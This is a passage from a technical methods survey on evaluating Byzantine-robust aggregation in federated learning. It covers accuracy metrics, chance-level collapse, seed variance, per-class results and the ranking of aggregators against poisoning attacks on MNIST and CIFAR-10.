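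The drop in accuracy from the attack-free run separates the harm done by the attack from the limits of the model. But it favors methods with low attack-free accuracy, since they have less to lose. Malinovsky and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, on CIFAR-10 with a residual network. A strong attack reduced Muon's accuracy from 88.1% to 30.4% and AdamW's from 66.7% to 17.2%. Muon lost about 58 points and AdamW about 50, yet Muon was more accurate in both conditions. Malinovsky and colleagues therefore do not treat these results as evidence about sensitivity to attack. They put more weight on results from a vision transformer, where the two optimizers started within two points of each other and Muon lost 5.6 points less. A paper that reports a drop should therefore also give both accuracies.

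Convergence proofs involve a similar choice of round. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) bounds the smallest expected gradient norm over all rounds, for losses that may curve more sharply where the gradient is large. Malinovsky and colleagues' theorem for general losses bounds the average over rounds, which is the same as a bound for a round picked at random, and they point out that it doesn't cover the final model. Neither theorem rules out a bad last round, so a paper that proves such a result still has to measure final accuracy.

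### Worst-case maximal accuracy

ByzFL summarizes each setup with what González and colleagues call worst-case maximal accuracy. If aₖ(t) is the test accuracy at round t under attack k, the metric is

minₖ maxₜ aₖ(t).

ByzFL runs every attack the user lists, finds the highest accuracy the model reached under each, and reports the lowest of these accuracies. It plots the results as a heatmap with one cell for each combination of f and heterogeneity. The sample configuration has four values of f and three levels of heterogeneity, so each aggregator gets 12 cells. With two attacks and three seeds, each cell summarizes six training runs in one number.

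Taking the minimum over attacks is sensible, but taking the maximum over rounds first can hide a late collapse in accuracy. If Run A were an aggregator's worst result, the aggregator's heatmap cell would show 97%. An aggregator could even collapse under every attack in the suite and still score 97%, if each collapse came after accuracy had reached that level.

The metric also does not reflect damage from attacks that begin partway through training, as in Xie and colleagues' experiments. If a model reaches 97% accuracy before the first false vector arrives, its score will be at least 97% whatever the attackers do afterwards.

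A safer version uses the final round, T, and reports minₖ aₖ(T), which cannot exceed ByzFL's figure. *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, a small online project, does this for MNIST. It averages final-round accuracy over seeds and ranks each aggregation rule by its lowest result across attacks. Plain averaging scores 9.8%, and its worst attack is Gaussian noise. Under ByzFL's metric, its score would have included any accuracy it gained before the noise degraded the model.

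Reporting maximum test accuracy can be justified when the learning rate is too high for the last rounds, or when someone could realistically stop training at the best round. Reporting final accuracy as well requires no extra training, and a large gap between the two means accuracy fell late in training. ByzFL can also plot test accuracy by round for each attack.

### Who picks the best round

González and colleagues describe taking the maximum test accuracy across rounds. They therefore use the same images to choose the best round and to measure its accuracy, which breaks the usual rule that test data should play no part in choosing a model.

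On MNIST, the resulting bias is small. For a model with a true accuracy of 97%, the sampling error on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points. If 16 measurements had independent errors of this size, the largest error would average about 0.3 points. The actual bias should be smaller because every measurement uses the same images, which makes the errors strongly correlated.

Real swings in the model's quality matter much more. Suppose an attack makes accuracy fluctuate around a steady level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the fluctuations are independent and roughly normal, the best of 16 measurements is about 9 points above that level, and the best of 800 is about 16 points above it. Testing every round instead of every 50 would raise the reported maximum by 7 points without changing the training.

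In their main experiments, Malinovsky and colleagues hold out a fixed 10% of the training images (6,000 on MNIST) for validation and report the test accuracy of the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. This avoids the bias of selecting a checkpoint on the test images, but it would still select round 300 of Run A and hide the collapse.

For their more severe tests, Malinovsky and colleagues mostly switch to reporting the final model's accuracy. In one test, the model trained for 500 rounds without an attack and reached roughly 88% on CIFAR-10. The attackers then joined for 200 more rounds, and the final models scored between 82% and 85%. The best checkpoint in that test could have come from before the attack had done any harm.

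Selecting a checkpoint also requires someone to have clean data. A server that holds trustworthy validation images can keep the best model and discard later ones, so the accuracy of the selected checkpoint is realistic for that server. But the server could also use those images to judge the agents' updates, as FLTrust does, and a fair comparison would allow every aggregator to use them. If the validation images belong to the agents, Byzantine agents can lie about the results. For a server with no data of its own, final accuracy is the more realistic measure.

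### Seeds and spread

A random seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images, and often also the data split and which agents are Byzantine. Repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the result depends on these random choices. Most papers then report a mean and a standard deviation, which can be a poor summary of runs under attack.

Suppose five runs finish at 97%, 97%, 96%, 97% and 10% accuracy. Their mean is 79.4%, which is far from the accuracy of any run. Their standard deviation is 38.8 points, so one standard deviation above the mean is 118%, which is impossible. The median is 97%, which gives no sign of the collapse. Readers can see that four runs succeeded and one collapsed only if the paper lists or plots the individual runs.

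Bolatov and colleagues' MNIST results include a case where accuracy varied widely between seeds. They trained a small fully connected network on data sorted by label, with 20 agents, three of them Byzantine. They ran each setup with three seeds and reported final accuracy. When the attackers reversed their gradients, ordinary momentum training with one of the robust aggregators reached 76.5% ± 11.7. Their own method, which rescales every update to a fixed length, reached about 86% with a spread of at most 0.2 points.

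A result of 76.5 ± 11.7 over three runs could come from very different sets of accuracies. Runs at 64.8%, 76.5% and 88.2% would produce it, and would suggest a setup that is erratic in general. Two runs at 83.3% and one at 63.0% would also produce it, but would suggest a setup that usually works and occasionally goes wrong. No run can have collapsed, because with three runs and this standard deviation none can be more than about 17 points from the mean. The mean is very uncertain, since the usual 95% confidence interval would extend 29 points in each direction.

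That interval is wide largely because there are only three seeds. For roughly normal results, a 95% interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations each way with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Detecting rare collapses takes even more runs. If an aggregator collapses in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance of seeing no collapse with three seeds, 33% with five and 11% with ten. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

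The symbol ± also needs a definition, because it may stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. The standard deviation of the five runs above is 38.8 if the divisor is the number of runs minus one, and 34.7 if it is the number of runs. Malinovsky and colleagues state that their ± is always the standard deviation with the number of runs minus one as the divisor.

Papers that average over seeds and also take a maximum or minimum should state which they do first. Averaging two curves that peak at different rounds and then taking the maximum gives a lower number than averaging the two peaks. Averaging over seeds before taking the minimum over attacks can hide one collapsed run in a mediocre mean.

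### Comparing runs in pairs

Using the same seeds in every condition allows a paired comparison. For each seed, the experimenter subtracts the attack-free accuracy from the accuracy under attack, then compares these differences between methods. Chance effects shared by both runs, such as an unusually difficult data split, largely cancel.

In Malinovsky and colleagues' four-candidate test, the average lost 78.7 ± 1.0 points across six seeds, and the geometric median lost 51.7 ± 6.2. The difference is 27.0 points, with a 95% interval from 20.3 to 33.8, so the geometric median clearly helped in this test, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

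Pairing helps most when the difference is small. In the test that started from trained models, Malinovsky and colleagues used ten seeds to compare Muon with a simpler way of rescaling each layer's update. Under one attack, Muon lost 0.8 points less accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.9, so the advantage could be due to chance. Under a strong sign-flipping attack, it lost 1.9 points less, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.3. Final accuracies under the first attack varied between seeds by 2 to 3 points, so an unpaired comparison would have had an interval of about ±2.7 points, more than twice as wide as the paired one.

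Malinovsky and colleagues call these intervals exploratory because they didn't correct them for multiple comparisons. If a paper reports 20 such intervals and none of the differences is real, about one will still exclude zero by chance.

Paired accuracy results are informative only if the attack is the main difference between the runs. Malinovsky and colleagues' fixed-honest tests met this condition, but their main experiments did not, because the honest agents' data changed along with the attack. The fixed-honest tests also mostly used separate seeds for tuning the learning rate, which prevents a method from benefiting from the same lucky seed in both tuning and evaluation.

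### Accuracy by class

A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a model misclassifies every image of one class. On MNIST, a model that never recognizes one digit but correctly classifies 99% of the images of the other digits scores about 89%.

Something like this may have happened in Bolatov and colleagues' experiments. Under label flipping and their version of the mimic attack, several of their results have a mean of 91% to 92%, or in one case 95%, and a standard deviation of about 4.5. Others are close to 89% with no spread. This pattern would arise if each run ended near either 89% or 98%. For example, two runs at 89% and one at 98% have a mean of 92% and a standard deviation of 4.2 by the population formula or 5.2 by the sample formula. When the data are sorted by digit, each digit belongs mostly to two or three of the 20 agents, so three attackers could control nearly all the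 examples of one digit. Per-class accuracies would show whether this explanation is right.

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against the Stat-Opt attack on CIFAR-10. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 42.7%, while accuracy on the first class fell from 75.8% to 17.3%. They then removed 90% of the images of every class except the first and repeated the test.

| Measure | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attacked | Imbalanced, no attack | Imbalanced, attacked |
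|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% | 68% | 48% |
| Mean of the ten class accuracies | 70.8% | 42.7% | 52% | 27% |
| Accuracy on the first class | 75.8% | 17.3% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

Under attack, the model trained on imbalanced data had higher overall accuracy, 48% against 42.7%, but lower mean accuracy over classes. The two measures disagree because the first class dominates the overall figure and lost less accuracy. The figures under attack are not fully consistent, since the class accuracies would imply about 45% overall instead of 48% if the test set had the same imbalance as the training set, but the conclusion would be the same.

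The mean over classes, also called macro-accuracy, prevents a common class from dominating the result. It makes little difference on the standard MNIST test set, where every digit accounts for 9% to 11% of the images. It can also hide a weak class, as Malinovsky and colleagues' results for Muon on CIFAR-10 show:

| Condition | Macro-accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.0% | 72.4% ± 4.8 |
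| Mimic | 84.3% | 59.2% ± 10.8 |
| Shift against the honest mean | 74.0% | 25.1% ± 17.0 |

The last attack lowered macro-accuracy by 14 points and worst-class accuracy by 47. Worst-class accuracy varies widely between seeds, and the worst class may also differ, so the measure is more useful for flagging a problem than for making fine comparisons. It also needs an attack-free baseline. With normalized gradient descent, worst-class accuracy was only 14.6% without an attack, so a value near zero under attack was a drop of less than 15 points.

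### Accuracy by agent

The same model can be much more useful to some agents than to others when their data differ. To measure this, the experimenter tests the server's model on a separate set of test images for each honest agent. Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed reported per-agent results.

Khan and colleagues recorded each agent's accuracy on FEMNIST. Without an attack, the model scored 82% overall, and individual agents' accuracies clustered around that figure. Under attack, overall accuracy fell to 66%, and most agents scored below it, so the overall figure overstated the accuracy for a typical agent. This can happen if a minority of agents with many images or easy handwriting raises the overall figure.

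Per-agent results add less on MNIST than on FEMNIST. When agents differ only in their mix of digits, an agent's expected accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by that agent's mix, so per-class results and a table of each agent's class counts contain most of the same information. Per-agent tests become necessary when agents also differ in handwriting or image quality. ByzFL can store metrics for each agent, and its sample configuration turns this setting on. A plot of all the agents' accuracies, or the lowest tenth of them, is more informative than another average.

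### What a paper should report

Another group can repeat an experiment only if the paper or its published code gives the following:

- the dataset version, the training, validation and test images, and the number of images of each class that each agent held
- the network, training loop, number of rounds, batch size, learning-rate schedule, momentum and numerical precision
- n and f, whether Byzantine agents replaced honest ones, and what data they had
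- the aggregator with all its settings, including any pre-aggregation and the value of f it assumed
- each attack's formula, its strength or search grid, what the attackers could see, and the round when they started
- how often the experimenter measured accuracy, which summary the tables use, and which images and seeds guided the choice of checkpoint and settings
- the result of every run, what the seeds controlled, and the meaning of ±
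- attack-free results for the same honest agents, with both the plain average and the aggregator under test
- per-class accuracy, and per-agent accuracy where agents differ in more than their class mix

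## What a fall to chance-level accuracy shows

Researchers often judge an attack by whether it causes collapse, a fall in accuracy to chance level. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier call an attack that leaves a model unusable an "availability attack", and say theirs "degrades the model's performances to random-level". They argue that earlier attempts to poison the training data of neural networks failed by that standard, because those attempts lowered accuracy only slightly.

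Chance-level accuracy is a convenient criterion because it means the same thing for every model and aggregator. A 20-point loss is hard to compare between a model that started at 99% and one that started at 70%, but a model at chance is no better than one that ignores the image, whatever its starting accuracy. The experimenter also doesn't have to choose how large a loss counts as success. Holding the damage constant also lets experimenters compare attacks by what they require. Bouaziz and colleagues chart known availability attacks this way, by how much the attacker knows and how freely it can act.

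A score near 10% can have several causes, however, and some of them say little about the attack or the aggregator.

### Chance on MNIST is a range

The ten digits are not equally common in MNIST. Newman, Kilmer and Horesh (2017), in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*, list how many images there are of each. A model that gives the same answer to all 10,000 test images scores that digit's share of the test set:

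| Constant answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 980 | 1,135 | 1,032 | 1,010 | 982 | 892 | 958 | 1,028 | 974 | 1,009 |
| Accuracy | 9.80% | 11.35% | 10.32% | 10.10% | 9.82% | 8.92% | 9.58% | 10.28% | 9.74% | 10.09% |

Any classifier that ignores the image has an expected accuracy between 8.92% and 11.35%. Guessing digits uniformly at random gives 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A final accuracy of 11.35% is therefore no better than one of 9.80%, and such a difference doesn't justify ranking one aggregator above another.

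The exact accuracy can indicate what the model is doing. A score of 11.35% suggests that it always answers "1". Rounding removes some of this information. The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard* gives 9.8% for plain averaging, which fits a constant "0" or "4". Averaging over seeds removes more, since each run may settle on a different digit.

Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have exactly 1,000 test images per class, as *Training binary neural networks without floating point precision* (2023) notes for CIFAR-10. A model that predicts the same class for every image therefore scores exactly 10% on either test set. If every seed gives 10.00%, the models are almost certainly doing this, because the accuracy of random guesses would vary slightly between seeds.

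These figures apply only to the standard test sets. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes experiments that hold out a tenth of the 42,000-image Kaggle version for testing. Anyone who makes a split like this has to recount the images in each class.

In *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), the accuracy of plain averaging under a strong IPM attack varies across four settings: 9.80%, 10.87%, 10.50% and 10.11%. A second rule has the same scores in the last three. Matches to two decimal places would be unlikely by chance, but they would occur if both rules produced models that gave the same constant answer on the same test images. None of those three scores equals a digit's share of the standard test set, so the paper may have used a different test set.

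### When the outputs are not numbers

Computers use the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, such as infinity minus infinity. If training produces a NaN in the model's parameters, it usually spreads until every output is NaN, but the scoring code may still report an accuracy. The bug report *Training loss is NaN sometimes (PyTorch Backend)* shows a training log with a loss of "nan" next to an accuracy of 10.03%.

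The accuracy depends on how the software picks an answer. A classifier has one output per digit, and the code usually takes the position of the largest. PyTorch's function for this is *torch.argmax*. Its documentation specifies that the function returns the first position if there is a tie, but it doesn't cover NaN.

Indirect evidence suggests that PyTorch's argmax function would return "0" as the predicted digit when all ten outputs are NaN. NumPy's documentation gives an example in which its own argmax returns the position of a NaN rather than that of the largest number. Supermodel's *bool Class*, a page that reproduces part of PyTorch's source code, shows that the comparison for finding the smallest value selects a NaN over any number and, of two NaNs, the one in the lower position. If PyTorch's argmax treats NaNs the same way, a model whose outputs are all NaN would predict "0" for every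 image and score 9.80% on MNIST.

The accuracy may also depend on the PyTorch version. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6 found that argmax returned the last index when values tied, and someone replying recalled that version 1.7 had fixed this. With the older behaviour, a model with ten identical outputs would predict "9" for every image and score 10.09%.

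An experimenter can check which class argmax returns for all-NaN outputs by running it on ten NaNs in the installed version of the library. Counting and reporting the test images with NaN or infinite outputs is better still, because then numerical failures don't appear in a table as ordinary wrong answers.

### Three routes to chance

The loss and the confusion matrix help show how a model reached chance level. A confusion matrix is a table with one row for each true digit and one column for each possible answer. If the model always gives the same answer, all the images fall in one column.

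| Route | Cross-entropy loss | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled model | Near ln 10 = 2.303 | Often one column, typically "1" on MNIST |
| Confident constant answer | Well above 2.303 | One column |
| Numerical explosion | Huge, infinite or NaN | Often one column, probably "0" if all outputs are NaN |

A stalled model has learned nothing useful from the images. If it gives each digit a probability of 10%, its loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303. It may learn how common each digit is, but this lowers the loss only to about 2.301. The model then predicts "1" for every image, because "1" is the most common digit in both the training and test sets, and scores 11.35%.

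An attacker can cause such a stall in a single round of plain averaging. One Byzantine agent can set the average to any vector u, including u = θₜ/η. The update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηu then sets every parameter to zero. In a simple network with ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive, every hidden unit now outputs zero. Honest gradients can then change only the last layer's biases, the constants added to the ten outputs. The model can therefore learn only how common each digit is, even if the attacker never sends another false vector.

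A model that confidently gives the same answer for every image has a much higher loss. If it gives "0" a probability of 99% and divides the rest equally among the other digits, its loss on the MNIST test set is about 6.1. Its accuracy is 9.80%, the same as that of a model whose outputs are all NaN.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested attacks on CIFAR-10 that were meant to disrupt training in different ways. Gradient ascent reverses the average gradient, so that training increases the loss. Their orthogonal attack turns the average at a right angle to the honest gradient, which should stall training. Against plain averaging, accuracy ended at about 10% under both attacks. It's impossible to tell from these accuracies whether the orthogonal attack stalled the model or pushed it so far that it broke down numerically.

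### Explosions and privacy noise

Four robust rules failed in Li and colleagues' noise test on Fashion-MNIST partly because the honest agents' gradients exploded. Without gradient clipping or batch normalization, the training loss spiked suddenly when 12 of the 60 agents sent noise, and it ended at a large value. Li and colleagues conclude that the false updates pushed the model off course and also made it more prone to exploding gradients.

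Some noise may get past the aggregator and move the model to a point where the loss is very steep. The honest agents would then compute very large gradients, and the next step would overshoot even further. By that stage, the aggregator could reject every false vector and still apply an update that badly damages the model. Repeating the run with clipping or batch normalization shows how much of the failure depends on the training recipe.

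Another of their experiments combined the ALIE attack with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each agent's update to hide information about its data. The standard deviation of the noise is inversely proportional to the privacy budget ε, so lowering ε from 100 to 1 makes the noise 100 times as large.

At ε = 100, every rule was about as accurate as without privacy noise. At ε = 1, accuracy was close to random guessing when 10% of the agents were Byzantine. The attack alone can't explain this, because it was far less harmful at ε = 100. The noise hides the honest gradients, and it can also strengthen ALIE. In that attack, the attackers set their shift as a multiple of the honest vectors' standard deviation, so the shift grows with the noise if they compute that deviation from noisy vectors.

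To separate these effects, an experimenter needs a run at ε = 1 with no attackers. If accuracy in that run is also near 10%, the privacy noise alone is enough to prevent learning, and the attacked run can't be used to judge the aggregator. If accuracy is much higher, the collapse in the attacked run comes from the noise and the attack together.

### Accuracy below chance

Accuracy can fall below chance. *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)* (2025) defines the goal of an untargeted attack as a model that is wrong on every input, which would mean 0% accuracy. Li and colleagues similarly describe the attacker as trying to minimize accuracy on any test input. By these definitions, an attack that reduces accuracy to chance level (10%) has not fully achieved its goal.

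A model trained on flipped labels can score lower without having learned less. Suppose every training label l becomes 9 − l. No digit keeps its own label, because 9 is odd. If a network learns these labels as well as it would normally learn the true ones, it predicts 9 − l for about 98% of the test images. At most about 2% of its predictions can then be correct, and only about 0.2% are if its mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine digits. The network has still learned to tell the digits apart, and subtracting each prediction from 9 would restore 98% accuracy.

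Label flipping by a minority of agents normally doesn't reduce accuracy to chance level. If all agents hold similar data and a share φ of the images has flipped labels, the true label is more common than the false one as long as φ is below one half, so a well-trained network using plain averaging should keep choosing the true label. Above one half, it should switch to the false one, and accuracy should fall to nearly zero without settling at 10%.

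On the standard MNIST test set, an accuracy clearly below 8.9% means that the model's answers depend on the image. An accuracy of about 10% doesn't prove that the answers are independent of the image. A model could label every 0 correctly but call each 1 a "2", each 2 a "3" and so on, with each 9 called a "1". It would score 9.80% even though it distinguishes all ten digits perfectly.

A simple check is to relabel each of the model's answers as the true digit that most often leads to it, then recompute accuracy. This raises the flipped model to about 98% and the model with shifted names to 100%. A model that always gives the same answer gets only 11.35%, because its answer is relabelled "1", the most common digit in the test set. Random guessing scores slightly higher because the relabelling is chosen on the same test images used to measure accuracy.

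The choice of summary statistic can also hide scores below chance. Bouaziz and colleagues report the best validation accuracy from each run. A result of 10% in their tables is strong evidence of collapse, because the model did no better than chance at any measured point. But it wouldn't show whether gradient ascent had pushed accuracy down to 3% for part of the run.

### Ranking attacks that all reach 10%

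Attacks that all reduce accuracy to chance level can't be ranked by final accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues tested gradient ascent, the orthogonal attack and a version of ALIE that tunes its strength to the aggregator. They varied the share of false gradients per round from 1% to 48% and used two optimizers with plain averaging. All 42 final accuracies were between 9.8% and 10.3%, so the differences between them don't show which attack is stronger.

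The attacks only separated when the server used Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 10% false gradients. The table gives the best validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | 1% false | 5% false | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 65.1% | 63.2% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| Orthogonal | 65.1% | 65.3% | 65.9% | 10.0% |
| Tuned ALIE | 41.7% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.9% |

ALIE caused collapse with 10% false gradients, while gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack needed 20%. Only ALIE did so without exceeding the share that Multi-Krum was set to tolerate. The other two attacks have the same smallest share that causes collapse, but accuracy under them differs by 32 points at a share of 10%, so the full row is worth printing along with the smallest share.

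The smallest number of Byzantine agents that causes collapse, or smallest f, can be used to compare attacks or aggregators. A lower value means a stronger attack when the aggregator is fixed, and a higher value means a more robust aggregator when the attack is fixed. Its precision depends on which values the experimenter tries. The table shows only that ALIE's threshold is above 5% and at most 10%, and that the other two are above 10% and at most 20%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) tests MNIST with 200 agents and Byzantine shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so neighbouring values of f are 20 agents apart.

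Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time locates the threshold more exactly with few runs. With 50 agents and f below one half, where the guarantees of ordinary robust rules end, five runs are enough to find the threshold among the 24 possible values or show that there is none. This method assumes that adding attackers never improves accuracy, so the values on either side of the result are worth checking. The experimenter also has to decide whether to change the aggregator's own setting for f at each step or leave it fixed, as in the table.

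Collapse needs a precise definition, because a mean of 15.0% is close to chance but may still be above it. On MNIST, a sensible cutoff is about 12%, which is the top of the chance range plus a small margin. The cutoff should apply to individual runs rather than their mean, because runs of the same attack can end differently. Bouaziz and colleagues tested an attack that used poisoned images whose gradients imitated ALIE, and with 1% poisoned images and plain averaging, three of the four runs diverged. A paper could report the smallest f at which at least half of the runs collapse, and state how many did.

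Parsa and colleagues report that centered clipping, with and without bucketing, diverged on MNIST under an attack they call the double attack. Divergence usually means that the loss or parameters grow without settling. This often leads to chance-level accuracy, but the two are distinct. A table with both the final loss and the accuracy avoids the ambiguity.

Another way to rank attacks is by the fewest attacked rounds they need to cause collapse, but this doesn't help much with plain averaging. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) notes that one attacked round is often enough to ruin an unprotected model, and the attack that sets all parameters to zero shows why. Bouaziz and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small two-class problem. They trained a network on 1,000 points, then took one gradient step on data that included copies of a mislabelled point. With 10% of the data poisoned, the most harmful point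 brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Against a robust rule, attacks that need the same f can differ in how many rounds they take to reduce accuracy to chance. A fair comparison starts every attack from the same trained model, tests accuracy after each round, and continues with honest training after the attack stops. A model that recovers within a few rounds was damaged much less than one that stays at chance. In the extreme case, the attack leaves NaN parameters, which honest updates can't repair because adding any number to NaN gives NaN. The server then has to restore an earlier copy of the model.

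### A rescaled score

Most attacked models end up somewhere between chance and their attack-free accuracy. A rescaled score puts them on a common scale:

(A − c)/(A₀ − c),

where A is accuracy under attack, A₀ is attack-free accuracy and c is chance level. The score is 1 if the attack does no harm and 0 at chance. With A₀ = 98% and c = 10%, an accuracy of 54% gives 44/88 = 0.5, so the model has kept half of its advantage over chance. Accuracy below chance gives a negative score.

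The rescaled score is useful when attack-free accuracies differ. In Malinovsky and colleagues' comparison of two optimizers on CIFAR-10, Muon lost more accuracy points than AdamW but kept about twice as large a share of its advantage over chance, with a rescaled score of 0.26 compared with 0.13 for AdamW.

The score also allows for different chance levels. On Karimireddy and colleagues' long-tailed version of MNIST, a model that always gives the same answer would be about 50% accurate, so c is about 50%. The median's accuracy without an attack then gives a score of about 0.62 relative to the plain average. Using c = 10% would give 0.79 and overstate the median's performance.

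On the standard MNIST test set, the choice of c matters little unless accuracy is near chance. In the example with 54%, the score is 0.51 with c = 8.92% and 0.49 with c = 11.35%. But an accuracy of 10.5% is above chance with the first value and below it with the second, so scores very close to zero shouldn't be used for ranking. The score is also unreliable when A₀ is low. If a model reaches only 15% without an attack, a random one-point change in accuracy moves its score by 0.2.

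The rescaled score gives little weight to small losses at high accuracy. A fall from 98% to 96% leaves a score of 0.98, although the model makes twice as many errors. Where errors have serious consequences, the ratio of error rates is also worth reporting.

### Losses too small to notice

Real attackers may prefer to avoid collapse, which is an important objection to using it as a measure. An operator who sees accuracy fall to 10% knows at once that something is wrong and can stop training or restore an earlier model. Bouaziz and colleagues found that early stopping limited the effects of their attack with poisoned images. But a model that reaches 95% instead of 98% may be deployed without anyone suspecting an attack.

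Small losses are hard to detect because the operator of a real system has no attack-free run for comparison and because measured accuracy is subject to sampling error. If the server has 200 clean images and the model's true accuracy is 97%, that error has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so a loss of two points could easily be chance. A fall to 10% would be obvious from 20 images.

Checking the agents' messages may not help either. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that false updates can have plausible values, distances or directions and still damage the model.

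Attacks can also slow training without much effect on final accuracy. Bouaziz and colleagues tested poisoned images against a network trained with the Adam optimizer and plain averaging. Without an attack, the network reached its best validation accuracy of 67.1% after four passes over the data. When 20% of the images were poisoned to imitate gradient ascent, it took 34 passes to reach its best accuracy of 61.2%. The rescaled score is 0.90, and the attack would be classed as a failure under a test for collapse, but training took more than eight times as long to reach its best result. Bouaziz and colleagues consider such slowdowns important because large models are expensive to train.

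Counting collapses can also miss differences between defences. In Parsa and colleagues' MNIST test, where 40% of the agents reversed their gradients, their own method was 3.6% more accurate than the next best. A count of collapses would give both methods the same score if neither collapsed.

An attacker who can reduce a model to chance-level accuracy can often do milder damage by attacking in fewer rounds or with fewer agents, so a collapse in testing suggests that smaller losses, which would be harder to notice, are also possible. However, an aggregator that never collapses may still lose a few points of accuracy under every attack.

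## Comparing aggregators across attacks

When several aggregators are tested against several attacks, their ranking depends on how the experimenter reduces each aggregator's results to one number. Published rankings can contradict each other. In one public comparison on MNIST, Bulyan ranks first of five rules, and in another it ranks 17th of 18.

### Building the table

The experimenter fixes the dataset, network, split, training recipe, n and f, then trains once for every combination of aggregator, attack and seed. The results table should have one row per aggregator, including the plain average, and one column per attack, plus a column for training without an attack. Each cell gives final accuracy averaged over the seeds. If an attack has a strength parameter, the cell should give the lowest of these averages among the strengths tried. Six aggregators including the plain average, five attacks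 plus the no-attack case, and five seeds require 180 runs before any search over strengths.

There are three common ways to rank the rows. The mean over attacks estimates accuracy if every attack in the table is equally likely. The worst case is the lowest accuracy in the row, and is appropriate when the attacker knows the rule and chooses the most harmful attack. The win count is the number of attacks under which a rule scored highest, however small the margin.

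### One table, three rankings

The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, part of a small individual project called velocity-fl, gives a complete table for MNIST. ArKrum is a variant of Krum.

| Rule | ALIE | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Gaussian noise | IPM | Fang attack (Krum version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 96.5% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 9.8% | 89.3% | 13.4% |
| Krum | 96.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
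| Multi-Krum | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Bulyan | 96.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| ArKrum | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 9.6% |

The three methods reduce it as follows. The last column counts the attacks under which each rule beat the plain average.

| Rule | Mean | Worst case | Wins | Better than plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | 95.8% | 95.7% | 2 | 5 of 6 |
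| Multi-Krum | 94.1% | 93.8% | 0 | 5 of 6 |
| Krum | 91.8% | 90.9% | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| ArKrum | 81.5% | 9.6% | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| Plain average | 64.8% | 9.8% | 1 | – |

ArKrum has the most wins, the fourth-best mean accuracy and the lowest worst-case accuracy. Its worst case of 9.6% is below plain averaging's 9.8%, but both are at chance level, so the difference is not meaningful. Plain averaging fell to or near chance level under two attacks, and ArKrum under only one.

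ArKrum's three wins are weak evidence in its favour because it beat Bulyan by only 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 points, or about 50, 10 and 50 test images. Bulyan was never more than 0.5 points behind the best rule, while ArKrum was 86 points behind under the Fang attack. On these results, Bulyan is the safer choice when the attack can't be predicted.

An aggregator's number of wins depends on which other aggregators are in the table. Without ArKrum, Bulyan would win under five of the six attacks. The mean also depends on which attacks are included. Without the Fang attack, ArKrum would have the highest mean, by less than 0.1 points, and adding more attacks that it handles well would make its one collapse even harder to see in the mean.

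Adding near-copies of an attack already in the table doesn't change the worst-case accuracy. But worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall as attacks are added, so figures from suites of different sizes aren't comparable. Random error also tends to lower it. If a rule has the same true accuracy under six attacks and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest measured value will average about 1.3 points below the true accuracy.

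The worst-case result across attacks is still the best single number for judging robustness. González and colleagues chose a worst-case measure for ByzFL because aggregators often do well against the attacks they were designed for and worse against others. A paper can also report the mean and include the full table of results for readers who expect a particular kind of attack.

### Attacks that repeat each other

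Krum scored exactly 90.9% under five attacks, which suggests that it never selected a false vector in those runs. If the false vectors are far enough from the honest ones, they don't appear among any honest vector's nearest neighbours, so Krum's choices depend only on the honest vectors. With the same seeds, training then proceeds identically whatever the attackers send. Multi-Krum and Bulyan show the same pattern.

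An older table also has identical scores for different attacks. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) trained a two-layer network on MNIST with 20 agents, five of them Byzantine. With FedAvg and IID data, Krum scored 95.35% under four of the six attacks.

ALIE was the exception in both tables, and it raised Krum's accuracy. Under ALIE, Krum reached 96.3% on the leaderboard. In Li, Ngai and Voigt's test with FedSGD and heterogeneous data, its accuracy rose from 78.6% without an attack to 93.8% with ALIE. This is probably because ALIE's false vector is the honest mean plus a small shift. When Krum selects that vector, the model moves almost along the honest mean, which is less noisy and more representative than any one agent's gradient. On MNIST, this benefit can outweigh the harm from the shift.

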